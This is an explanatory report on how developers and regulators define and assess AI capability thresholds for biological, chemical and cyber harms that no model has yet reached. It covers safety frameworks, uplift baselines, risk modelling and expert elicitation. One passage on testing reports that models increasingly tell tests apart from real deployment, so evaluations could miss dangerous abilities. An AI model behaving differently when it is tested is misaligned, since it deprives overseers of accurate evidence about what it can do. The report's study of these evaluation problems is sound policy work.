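# Assessing risks from AI capability thresholds that no model has yet reached

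## What a capability threshold is and why it is assessed in advance

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI system at which its developer, or a regulator, requires stronger safeguards because the risk would otherwise be severe. For example, a model reaches a common threshold for biological weapons if it can help someone with only basic scientific training to make and use such a weapon, when that person would have failed with ordinary tools such as a search engine. A developer that adopts this threshold commits to tighten security, restrict access or hold the model back if a model reaches it.

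A threshold is harder to assess when no model has reached it, because nobody can observe the ability or the harm it would do. Developers still cannot leave such thresholds for later. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for instance, asks each signatory to define at least one tier of risk that its model has not reached. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, reproduces the clause.

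### Models, weights and access

General-purpose AI models learn from large amounts of data to perform many kinds of tasks, such as writing text and software. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, states that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run or alter the model without paying to train it.

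A developer's control over a model therefore depends on who holds the weights. Under hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests through an application or a programming interface. The developer can screen requests and answers, look for patterns of abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Some arrangements fall in between, such as hosted access that lets customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, since most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

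Open release has benefits. People who could never afford to train a leading model can adapt one to a minority language or to medical note-taking, hospitals and firms can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and many more researchers can look for flaws. But malicious users can also strip out the safeguards and run the model where nobody is watching. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, open models may soon cross a threshold that only a closed model has crossed.

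### Threat models, uplift and thresholds

Developers set out their capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link the thresholds to safeguards and decisions. Each threshold is based on a threat model, a causal account of who could cause which harm with an AI system, and by what steps. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as the use of a biological weapon, and ask how a model might contribute to it, or start from a model's abilities and work forward to possible misuse. Good threat modelling does both, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

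In the biological example, an attacker has to obtain a pathogen, produce it and release it. The analyst asks what currently stops a novice from doing this, and which model capabilities would overcome that obstacle. Google DeepMind uses roughly this method. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to enable someone to follow them.

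The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than with a stated baseline of other tools. Researchers can measure it by giving one group a model and another only the internet, then comparing how well each does the same task. A model that recites alarming facts about pathogens may still give almost no uplift if a library would have served as well. The result can depend on the baseline, since a model may look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021 but unremarkable compared with its competitors.

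A capability threshold is different from a risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm, whatever capability produces it. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation can use numerical risk limits because they have long records of failures. AI developers have no comparable record, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that their risk estimates are mostly qualitative and that any numbers come largely from expert opinion. Developers build their frameworks around capabilities partly because capabilities are easier to test than the probability of a catastrophe. A model above a capability threshold may still be safe to offer if its safeguards hold, so the developer also has to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place.

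Frameworks cover only a narrow set of risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists three threat models as the most common: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself, which could speed up everything else. The Frontier Model Forum reserves frameworks for risks where the model adds something to existing tools, there is a credible path to disaster, and the damage would be very large and either sudden or irreversible. To illustrate "very large", it cites the British government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

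### Why assessment comes before the capability

Safeguards take months or years to build. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis of the AI developer Anthropic's framework, includes an account of how much effort the company's current protections took. The account comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the framework's latest revision. These protections include automated filters on conversations about chemical and biological weapons, and security against theft of the model weights. Karnofsky also holds that the highest grade of security on the research institute RAND's scale is not possible at present. A developer that began work on such protections only once a model needed them would have to withhold the model until they were ready or run it with too little protection. Governments move even more slowly, since major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into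 effect, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month.

Testing is also slow. Irene Solaiman estimates in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that substantial research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. The results are not always conclusive. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

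A developer may never see a model clearly cross a threshold. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards as a precaution. A developer can do this only if the safeguards are ready by the planned release.

A developer that hosts its model can correct a mistake by restricting access. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that before the public launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI offered the model only to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that assessors could examine its capabilities first. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of their hacking abilities. Nobody can recall published weights, and plans for a gradual release can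 fail too. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days later. Nearly all of the assessment of an open-weight model therefore has to happen before release.

### The cost of acting on a danger that may not come

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is the standard example of caution that may have been unnecessary. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights, tiny by current standards, but it wrote unusually coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It therefore published only a much smaller version, and said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was not sure the decision was right. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and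 OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among language processing researchers as largely negative, with some arguing that the company had no reason to withhold the model except to attract publicity.

OpenAI then released larger versions step by step, and published the largest after nine months. It said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Partners at Cornell University had also asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing it seemed to add little danger. Other organisations had meanwhile released larger language models.

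The evidence is too weak to conclude that the delay achieved nothing, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of the period and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The delay gave researchers time to work. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, though it did not consider this accurate enough to use alone. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI cited the benefits they had seen from the smaller models and the scarcity of misuse among their reasons for publishing the rest. However, outside researchers without a partnership agreement waited most of a year for the full model. The feared harm was also fairly modest,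 so the episode is a poor guide to how long a developer should wait when the threat is a pandemic.

A more recent objection comes from a developer, Anthropic. Its framework used to specify safeguards for two levels of capability beyond its current models. In February 2026 the company cut this to one, arguing that fixing safeguards for more distant levels was "overly rigid". It also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, because it thought a developer that pauses alone would just fall behind less careful rivals. And it said the old rules gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so would trigger very costly measures. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of rules that bound it, but Williams and Freund, who at first reacted badly to the change, largely accept its reasoning. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to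 weaken their own commitments. The point about incentives seems the most serious, because a threshold cannot work if it discourages the honest testing it depends on. But this is only a reason to avoid attaching heavy, inflexible duties to distant thresholds, not to stop assessing them in advance.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem policymakers face when they have to decide how to treat a new technology with little scientific evidence about its likely benefits and dangers. Acting early may entrench measures that turn out to be ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published by a United Nations body in July 2026, describes a starker version, in which clear evidence may arrive only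 when it is too late to use.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the dilemma arises because scientists do not yet understand the models well enough to predict or explain their behaviour, and because developers withhold much of what they know. More research and disclosure would therefore ease the dilemma but not remove it, because competition gives companies a reason to put speed before safety even when the evidence is good.

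The dilemma is most acute for a threshold that no model has reached, since there can be no record of incidents. Conditional commitments partly resolve it by having a developer decide now what it will do if a capability appears, and bear most of the cost only if it does. The Frontier Model Forum argues that this avoids both premature spending on safeguards and late protection, but that is true only if the warning comes early enough. Suppose a safeguard takes eighteen months to build and the tests give six months' notice. The developer could do everything it promised and still be a year late, unless it also held the model back. So the trigger has to be set some way below the dangerous level, and somebody has to estimate how fast models are approaching that level.

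### A short history

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, an early case of a developer timing publication based on the misuse it anticipated. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version late that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve that had done so. In 2025 and 2026 parts of the practice became law, notably through California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models.

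### The steps of an assessment

Assessing an unreached threshold takes seven steps, and assessors often return to an earlier step because of what they find at a later one.

1. Define the threshold. Write down the ability, the threat model behind it and the baseline for uplift, precisely enough that two assessors would agree on whether a model had reached it.
2. Estimate the harm that would follow if a model had the ability and nobody had added safeguards.
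3. Test how close the best current models are, after a serious effort to bring out everything they can do, and leave a margin for what the tests miss.
4. Forecast when a model will cross the threshold, with a range of dates wide enough to reflect how well such forecasts have done before.
5. Reason beyond the forecast, about systems trained with perhaps a hundred or a thousand times as much computation as today's, for which current trends may be a poor guide.
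6. Act on the result, by building the safeguards and meeting the legal duties that apply as the threshold comes near.
7. Decide on release, and in particular whether to publish the weights, given what the model can do now and what others could later make it do.

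## How to define a threshold for a capability no model has

Defining a threshold starts with deciding what to measure. Existing rules measure the computation used to train a model, what the model can do, the estimated risk, a real-world outcome, or how the model compares with others. These measures differ in how early anyone can apply them and how closely they track harm.

### What to measure

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked, set reporting duties at 10²⁶. Developers have to plan and pay for a training run, so they can tell whether a model will cross a compute threshold before it exists, which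 is earlier than they can for any other type of threshold.

However, training compute predicts a model's abilities only loosely, and those abilities predict harm only loosely. The link between compute and ability also weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a rate that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses for illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁵ training operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, and a model with that ability would fall below the European limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends compute thresholds only as an initial filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

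Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm. A developer can write one years ahead but can test it only once a model is at least partly trained. A capability threshold also leaves out much of what determines risk, such as how many people want to do harm, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared. The developer may also choose an ability that sounds alarming but isn't what holds attackers back.

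Risk thresholds are the kind of threshold most directly tied to harm. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A regulator can set such a limit before a technology exists, because the limit does not depend on what causes the harm. Applying the limit is much harder because it requires estimating the risk.

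A model reaches an outcome threshold when a specified event happens. For example, it reaches an AI research threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) once people have used it to speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates. The event may be easy to recognise, but the developer learns that a model has reached the threshold only afterwards. That may be tolerable for a gradual change that people can still slow down, but it is useless for a pandemic. Outcomes are more helpful for deciding which dangers should have a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

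Finally, a developer can compare its model with others. This takes little work, and the developer can do it as soon as it has test results. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. If so, Google's release probably adds little danger. But each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, each only slightly more useful to an attacker than the last. Every release looks acceptable by comparison, but the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

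A single ranking of models can also mislead, because a model that is weaker overall may be stronger at one step of an attack. Anthropic ran only automated biological tests on Claude Opus 4.8 because the model was less capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for novel weapons. But on one criterion in a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, Opus 4.8 scored 0.457 and Mythos Preview scored 0.088. Mythos Preview did better on most of the other measures, so the overall ranking is probably right.

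### Why capability thresholds still need a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly limit what the public cares about, which is deaths and damage. Risk thresholds also allow the same units for every danger. A developer that tolerates the same expected number of deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons can divide its safety effort between them consistently, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the developer to see a risk estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable. The developer can still choose which safeguards to use to bring the risk down.

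The case for capability thresholds is mostly practical, because they are easier to test than risk thresholds. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its overall risk is very hard to estimate, and a company with a numerical limit on risk has an incentive to produce low estimates. Setting that limit also requires deciding how much danger the benefits justify, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how to handle uncertainty.

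Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A causal model of how a capability leads to harm connects the two. For example, suppose society tolerates at most one additional catastrophic attack per thousand years, and analysts expect one serious attempt a year by novices who would almost certainly fail without AI. A model may then raise the chance of success per attempt by at most 0.1 percentage points, because at one attempt a year, that increase adds an average of one successful attack per thousand years. The capability threshold is the level of help that would cause that increase.

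If the number of attempts rose to ten a year, the tolerable increase would fall to 0.01 percentage points, but the wording of the capability threshold would stay the same. A capability threshold thus contains an assumption about how many attackers there are, and its author should write that assumption down. Translating a tolerable risk into a testable ability also requires judgement, because no practical trial could detect a change of 0.1 percentage points. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

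They also noticed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if an attacker with the capability would still lack the necessary materials. It can also hide disagreement, because two people may accept the same capability threshold even though one thinks the danger beyond it is a hundred times greater than the other does.

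### From a threat model to a sentence

A threat model may take up many pages, and the threshold has to reduce it to a sentence or two that a tester can use. Five elements need to survive:

- the actor, meaning who would do the harm, with what skills and resources
- the baseline, meaning the tools this actor would have without the model
- the task the actor has to complete
- the degree of help the model has to give
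- the consequence if the actor succeeds

If a definition leaves out one of these elements, each assessor will fill the gap differently. For instance, if it doesn't specify the actor, a trial on professional virologists and a trial on first-year students would be equally valid tests of the same threshold, and they would probably produce opposite results.

The current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show how large developers define thresholds in practice. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. It has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. OpenAI's framework, from May 2026, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for loss of control over a model. It has none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI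 calls its approach exploratory. In version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, Google calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels".

| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Task | Degree of help | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and deploy it | "Significantly help" | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
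| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities | The best AI models of 2023 | Design and deploy a new agent from start to finish | Replaces one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, CBRN Tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | The framework's general line of 50 deaths or $1 billion |
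| OpenAI, CBRN Tier 3 | An expert, or the model alone with laboratory equipment | None | Develop a novel threat, or complete the production cycle of a regulated or novel one | Enables the expert, or needs no human | For the expert route, a "highly dangerous" threat |
| OpenAI, cyber Tier 2 | Small organisations | None | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | "Substantial capability uplift" | The framework's general line |
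| OpenAI, cyber Tier 3 | The model with tools | None | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks | Needs no human, or only a broad goal | The framework's general line |
| Google, CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | "Reference scenarios" | "Uplift" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google, cyber | None | No generative AI | High-impact cyberattacks | "Sufficient uplift" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

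The degree-of-help column is the weakest, because "significantly", "meaningful", "substantial" and "sufficient" all leave the assessor to decide how much help is enough. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is better, because experts could at least use evidence to argue about whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. OpenAI's Tier 3 for cyberattacks avoids the problem by describing what the model does alone. It therefore needs no comparison group, although "many" and "hardened" still need definitions.

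The actor and consequence columns matter just as much. COVID-19, the reference point for severity in Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, killed at least seven million people, which is about five orders of magnitude above OpenAI's line of 50 deaths. OpenAI's line determines which dangers its framework covers, whereas Anthropic's wording narrows one particular threshold. Even so, a model that could help cause an outbreak with a thousand deaths would fall well within the scope of OpenAI's framework but well short of this Anthropic threshold.

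The two companies' thresholds also treat help to experts differently. A model might let a world-leading biologist design a dangerous new agent that the biologist could not have designed alone, but be of little use to a team without such a person. That model would seem to reach OpenAI's Tier 3, which covers a model that enables an expert to develop a novel threat. It would not reach Anthropic's threshold, since the team would still have to recruit the specialist. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much Claude Opus 4.8 might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise.

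Google's wording is closer to a risk threshold than a capability threshold. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so an assessor has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, as well as what the model can do. Google gives no figure for "severe", so the level is as hard to assess as a risk threshold but lacks the clear limit that would justify that difficulty. The framework also does not list the "reference scenarios" for CBRN weapons, so an outsider cannot tell from it which attacks count.

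In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for CBRN weapons, at which attacks could do "significant but not severe" harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against both levels. When no model has reached a threshold, an intermediate level gives the developer a reason to act earlier. But without figures, assessors could easily disagree about whether a harm is "significant" or "severe".

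### How the baseline moves the threshold

A change of baseline can move a threshold a long way even if every other word stays the same. Imagine a trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for part of a weapons project. The figures are invented:

| Tools | Success rate | How many times better the new model does |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 10 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 8% | 2.5 |
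| Best rival models today | 15% | 1.3 |
| The new model | 20% | – |

If "meaningful" help means tripling the success rate, the same new model crosses the threshold when compared with the tools of 2021 but not when compared with the models of 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, so a 2023 baseline already includes AI that can answer detailed scientific questions. Google's baseline of no generative AI is close to OpenAI's in this respect.

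Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how improvement is measured. The new model is 18 percentage points ahead of the tools of 2021 and 12 ahead of the models of 2023, so a ten-point threshold would count both as crossings. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to say whether it refers to a ratio or a difference. Ratios can mislead when the baseline is near zero, since going from one success in 10,000 attempts to three also triples the success rate.

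A baseline with a fixed date keeps the threshold in place while models improve, but it makes the comparison harder to run. Researchers cannot give a control group the internet of 2021, because search engines now include AI answers and people have published a great deal since. Participants may also have learned their science with the help of AI. Researchers would have to restrict the control group to a collection of older material and accept an approximate result.

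A rolling baseline, such as the best tools available on the day of release, is easier to reproduce. It also shows how much danger the model adds, which matters for the release decision. But with a rolling baseline, every new model on the market raises the threshold. It is safer to use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and to report the added danger separately. Anthropic similarly promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

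### Making a vague threshold testable

Google's cyber level is a good candidate for rewriting. A model reaches it by giving "sufficient uplift" with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. There is no actor, the task could be almost any serious attack, and the degree of help is circular, because uplift is sufficient if it leads to severe harm. A testable version, with figures chosen only for illustration, might read as follows:

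> A model reaches this threshold if teams using it shut down a replica of a regional hospital network at a rate at least 15 percentage points higher than similar teams without generative AI. Each team has three computer science graduates without professional security experience, who work for 30 days with freely available hacking tools. The replica runs fully updated software, and a professional security team defends it.

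Two assessors could now run the same trial and would probably reach the same verdict. The test no longer covers the severity of the harm, so analysts have to argue in the threat model that shutting down such a network could, for instance, kill more than 50 people. They should derive the 15 points from a risk threshold as far as possible, by estimating how many such teams exist and would attempt an attack.

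The new wording is more precise, but it covers only one kind of attack. A model might be excellent at stealing money from banks and still fail against the hospital network, so a developer would need several such definitions to cover what Google's single sentence covers loosely. The trial would also have to be very large. If teams without AI succeed 5% of the time, researchers need about 75 teams on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. That comes to 450 people for a month, not counting the defenders.

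So the developer also needs an indicator that is easier to measure, to decide when to run the full trial. Here it could be the share of the attack that the model completes on the replica without human help. OpenAI describes a process like this. It runs automated tests with preset performance levels, and if the results suggest that a model may have reached a new tier, it looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help. However, the framework's tiers don't include scores, so readers cannot tell what result would count.

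Anthropic has a serious objection to fixing tests in advance. In October 2024 it stopped tying its thresholds to prespecified tests, because these might miss new dangers or prove too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. In its 2026 policy, the company similarly says it cannot yet specify in great detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Tests do go out of date, which is a reason to define the threshold separately from the test, so that the developer can replace the test, explain why, and leave the threshold unchanged.

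### How definitions go wrong

Even detailed definitions can be ambiguous at the boundary between tiers. OpenAI illustrates each of its CBRN tiers with examples. Those for Tier 1, the lowest, include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and troubleshooting of common failures. Those for Tier 2 include detailed information, like that from a conversation with an expert, that allows accurate and successful troubleshooting. A model that is good at troubleshooting could fit either description. The main text does not resolve this ambiguity, because Tier 1 covers minimal advantage over public information and "minor uplift", Tier 2 starts at "meaningful" assistance, and the line between minor and meaningful is unclear.

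Other definitions have no measurable indicator, or only indicators loosely connected to the threshold. For novel weapons, Anthropic tests whether a model can design RNA sequences as well as human specialists. It compares the model with 57 people at the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and treats the model as notable if its average beats the group's 75th percentile. This standard is clear, but the people had at most three hours, while the threshold concerns a complete weapons programme. Anthropic calls success on the test a necessary but insufficient sign that a model can design novel sequences, which is only one part of such a programme. The threshold does not specify how many such signs would amount to replacing a specialist.

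These weaknesses are common across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each developer, they recorded a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that adopted the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

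The results for the four groups of criteria show where the difficulty lies:

| Group of criteria | Best practice combined | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

Thresholds fall under risk analysis and evaluation, the group with the lowest combined score. Developers could improve their governance a lot by copying one another, but there is much less good practice to copy on thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Koessler and colleagues would begin with this step, which most of the industry has neglected. Stelling and colleagues want developers to choose a measurable sign of danger and specify the measurable standard of protection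 required when it reaches a set level.

The scores measure documents rather than conduct, reflect the presence of a commitment more than its quality, and depend on the scorers' judgement. The researchers also concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since their standard comes from industries with decades of practice. All the wordings quoted above are newer than the study, but its central criticism of unmeasurable terms clearly applies to several of them.

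Another danger is that a developer changes the wording as its models approach the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could significantly help threat actors make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. In May 2026, Anthropic replaced this with the present requirement that the model substitute for scarce specialists. Anthropic says in its policy that it revised the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". In its report on Claude Opus 4.8, it called the change a clarification and said that its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

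The new wording is harder to meet because a model can give significant help without replacing a rare specialist, for example by saving an expert team months of work. The change is defensible if scarce expertise is the main barrier to novel weapons, because other kinds of help would then matter less, and almost any competent research assistant might count as "significantly" helpful under the old wording. But the threat model could be wrong about the main barrier, and the old wording protected against that possibility.

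The difference now matters in practice. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the models can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It concludes, "with some uncertainty", that they fall short of replacing rare experts. That conclusion does not settle whether they would significantly help a well-funded team, which the old wording required an assessor to judge.

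A developer should correct a threshold when it learns more, because nobody can perfectly define an ability that does not exist yet. Anthropic has revised its AI research threshold twice since April 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also publishes a change log, so outsiders can see what changed. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such a log, and reasons for each change, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment.

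When a developer changes the wording of a threshold, it can judge its most capable current model against both the old and the new wording and publish both verdicts. This shows whether the change affects how current models are judged, which a log of changes does not. If the verdicts agree, the change has made no difference so far. If the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the developer should keep the stronger safeguards in place until outside experts have examined its reasons for the change.

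## How to estimate the harm a future capability would cause

A risk model adds numbers to a threat model. It estimates how often people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do, first without the AI capability and then with it. Nobody can observe the second set of numbers before the capability exists, so most of them come from expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) describes a six-step version of the method that borrows from industries such as nuclear power and finance.

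### Building the model

An analyst first chooses a scenario, which specifies the kind of attacker, the target and the method of attack. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks alone. They kept a small set that past incidents made plausible and in which AI seemed likely to matter, then added a few novel elements. The estimate covers only the chosen scenario, so a model of ransom attacks on small firms leaves out attacks on power stations.

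The analyst then splits the scenario into quantities to estimate. For deliberate misuse, these are usually the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The analyst can also split an attempt into stages, such as getting into a network, spreading through it and locking the files. If an attack needs every stage, its chance of success is the product of each stage's chance, given that the earlier stages succeeded. Stages with chances of 50%, 40% and 25% therefore give an overall chance of 5%.

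Splitting the estimate into narrower questions makes each one easier to answer and shows where AI would help attackers most. But the analyst must then specify particular attack routes, and real attackers may take others. If experts answering separate questions picture different attacks, the combined figure may not describe any real attack.

Analysts next estimate the baseline, which is the risk without AI, from incident reports, crime statistics and past cases, and ask a specialist to review it. Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three.

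The analyst then estimates each quantity again on the assumption that attackers have the capability, and multiplies. In this invented example, criminal groups break into company networks and demand a ransom:

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 40 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 6 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 5% | 8% |
| Successful attacks per year | 4 | 19.2 |
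| Loss per success | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss per year | $40 million | $192 million |

The capability adds $152 million a year in losses, mostly because the groups attack more often. The extra attempts alone would raise the loss to $120 million, while the higher success rate alone would raise it to $64 million. A test that measured only whether a model makes each attack more likely to succeed would therefore miss most of the added loss.

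### Working backwards to a threshold

A regulator can use the same risk model to set a capability threshold. Suppose it will tolerate at most $60 million of added loss a year, which would bring the total to $100 million, or ten successful attacks. At a 5% success rate, ten successes take 200 attempts, or five for each group. The threshold therefore belongs at the point where an AI model would let each group make five attempts a year instead of two.

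This figure holds only if the success rate stays at 5%. If AI also raised the rate to 8%, ten successes would take 125 attempts, or about three per group. The limit therefore applies to attempts per group multiplied by the success rate, which may not exceed 0.25 successes per group per year. An analyst who expects a model to raise both should set the limit on attempts closer to three per group.

Nobody can test a model for "five attempts a year", so the analyst also has to translate the limit into a task. If the groups work all year round and an attempt currently takes 26 weeks, they would reach five attempts a year if a model cut that to about ten weeks. Researchers can measure how much time a model saves on the work involved. Koessler and colleagues suggest that analysts also use data about near misses and small-scale harm when they set a capability threshold.

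### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting judgements where data are scarce. SaferAI uses the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts first estimate each quantity alone. They then compare their answers and reasons and revise their estimates privately, and the organisers combine the results mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

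For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. For example, an expert might estimate 3 to 12 attempts per group, most likely 6, with 90% confidence. Asking for the range this way reduces overconfidence.

A capability is harder to describe when no model has it. Murray and colleagues do this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They pick a task and ask the experts to imagine a model that solves it more than nine times in ten but usually fails at anything harder. Repeating the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty produces a curve that links test results to risk. An analyst can then read off the score at which the risk becomes intolerable, before any model achieves it. However, a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people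 who understand both AI and the relevant field, and there are few of them.

### Combining uncertain estimates

Monte Carlo simulation shows how likely each level of annual loss is, if the experts' ranges for each quantity are right. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values to get one possible annual loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Multiplying everyone's best guesses instead would hide the uncertainty, while multiplying all the lowest values together and all the highest values together would exaggerate it.

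Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that each figure in the "With AI" column is correct to within a factor of two. The ranges are then 20 to 80 groups, 3 to 12 attempts, a success rate of 4% to 16%, and losses of $5 million to $20 million. If the four quantities vary independently and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the simulated losses fall between $48 million and $768 million. The median is still $192 million, but the average is about $274 million because a few very large losses pull it up. The loss exceeds the regulator's $100 million limit in about 78% of the runs.

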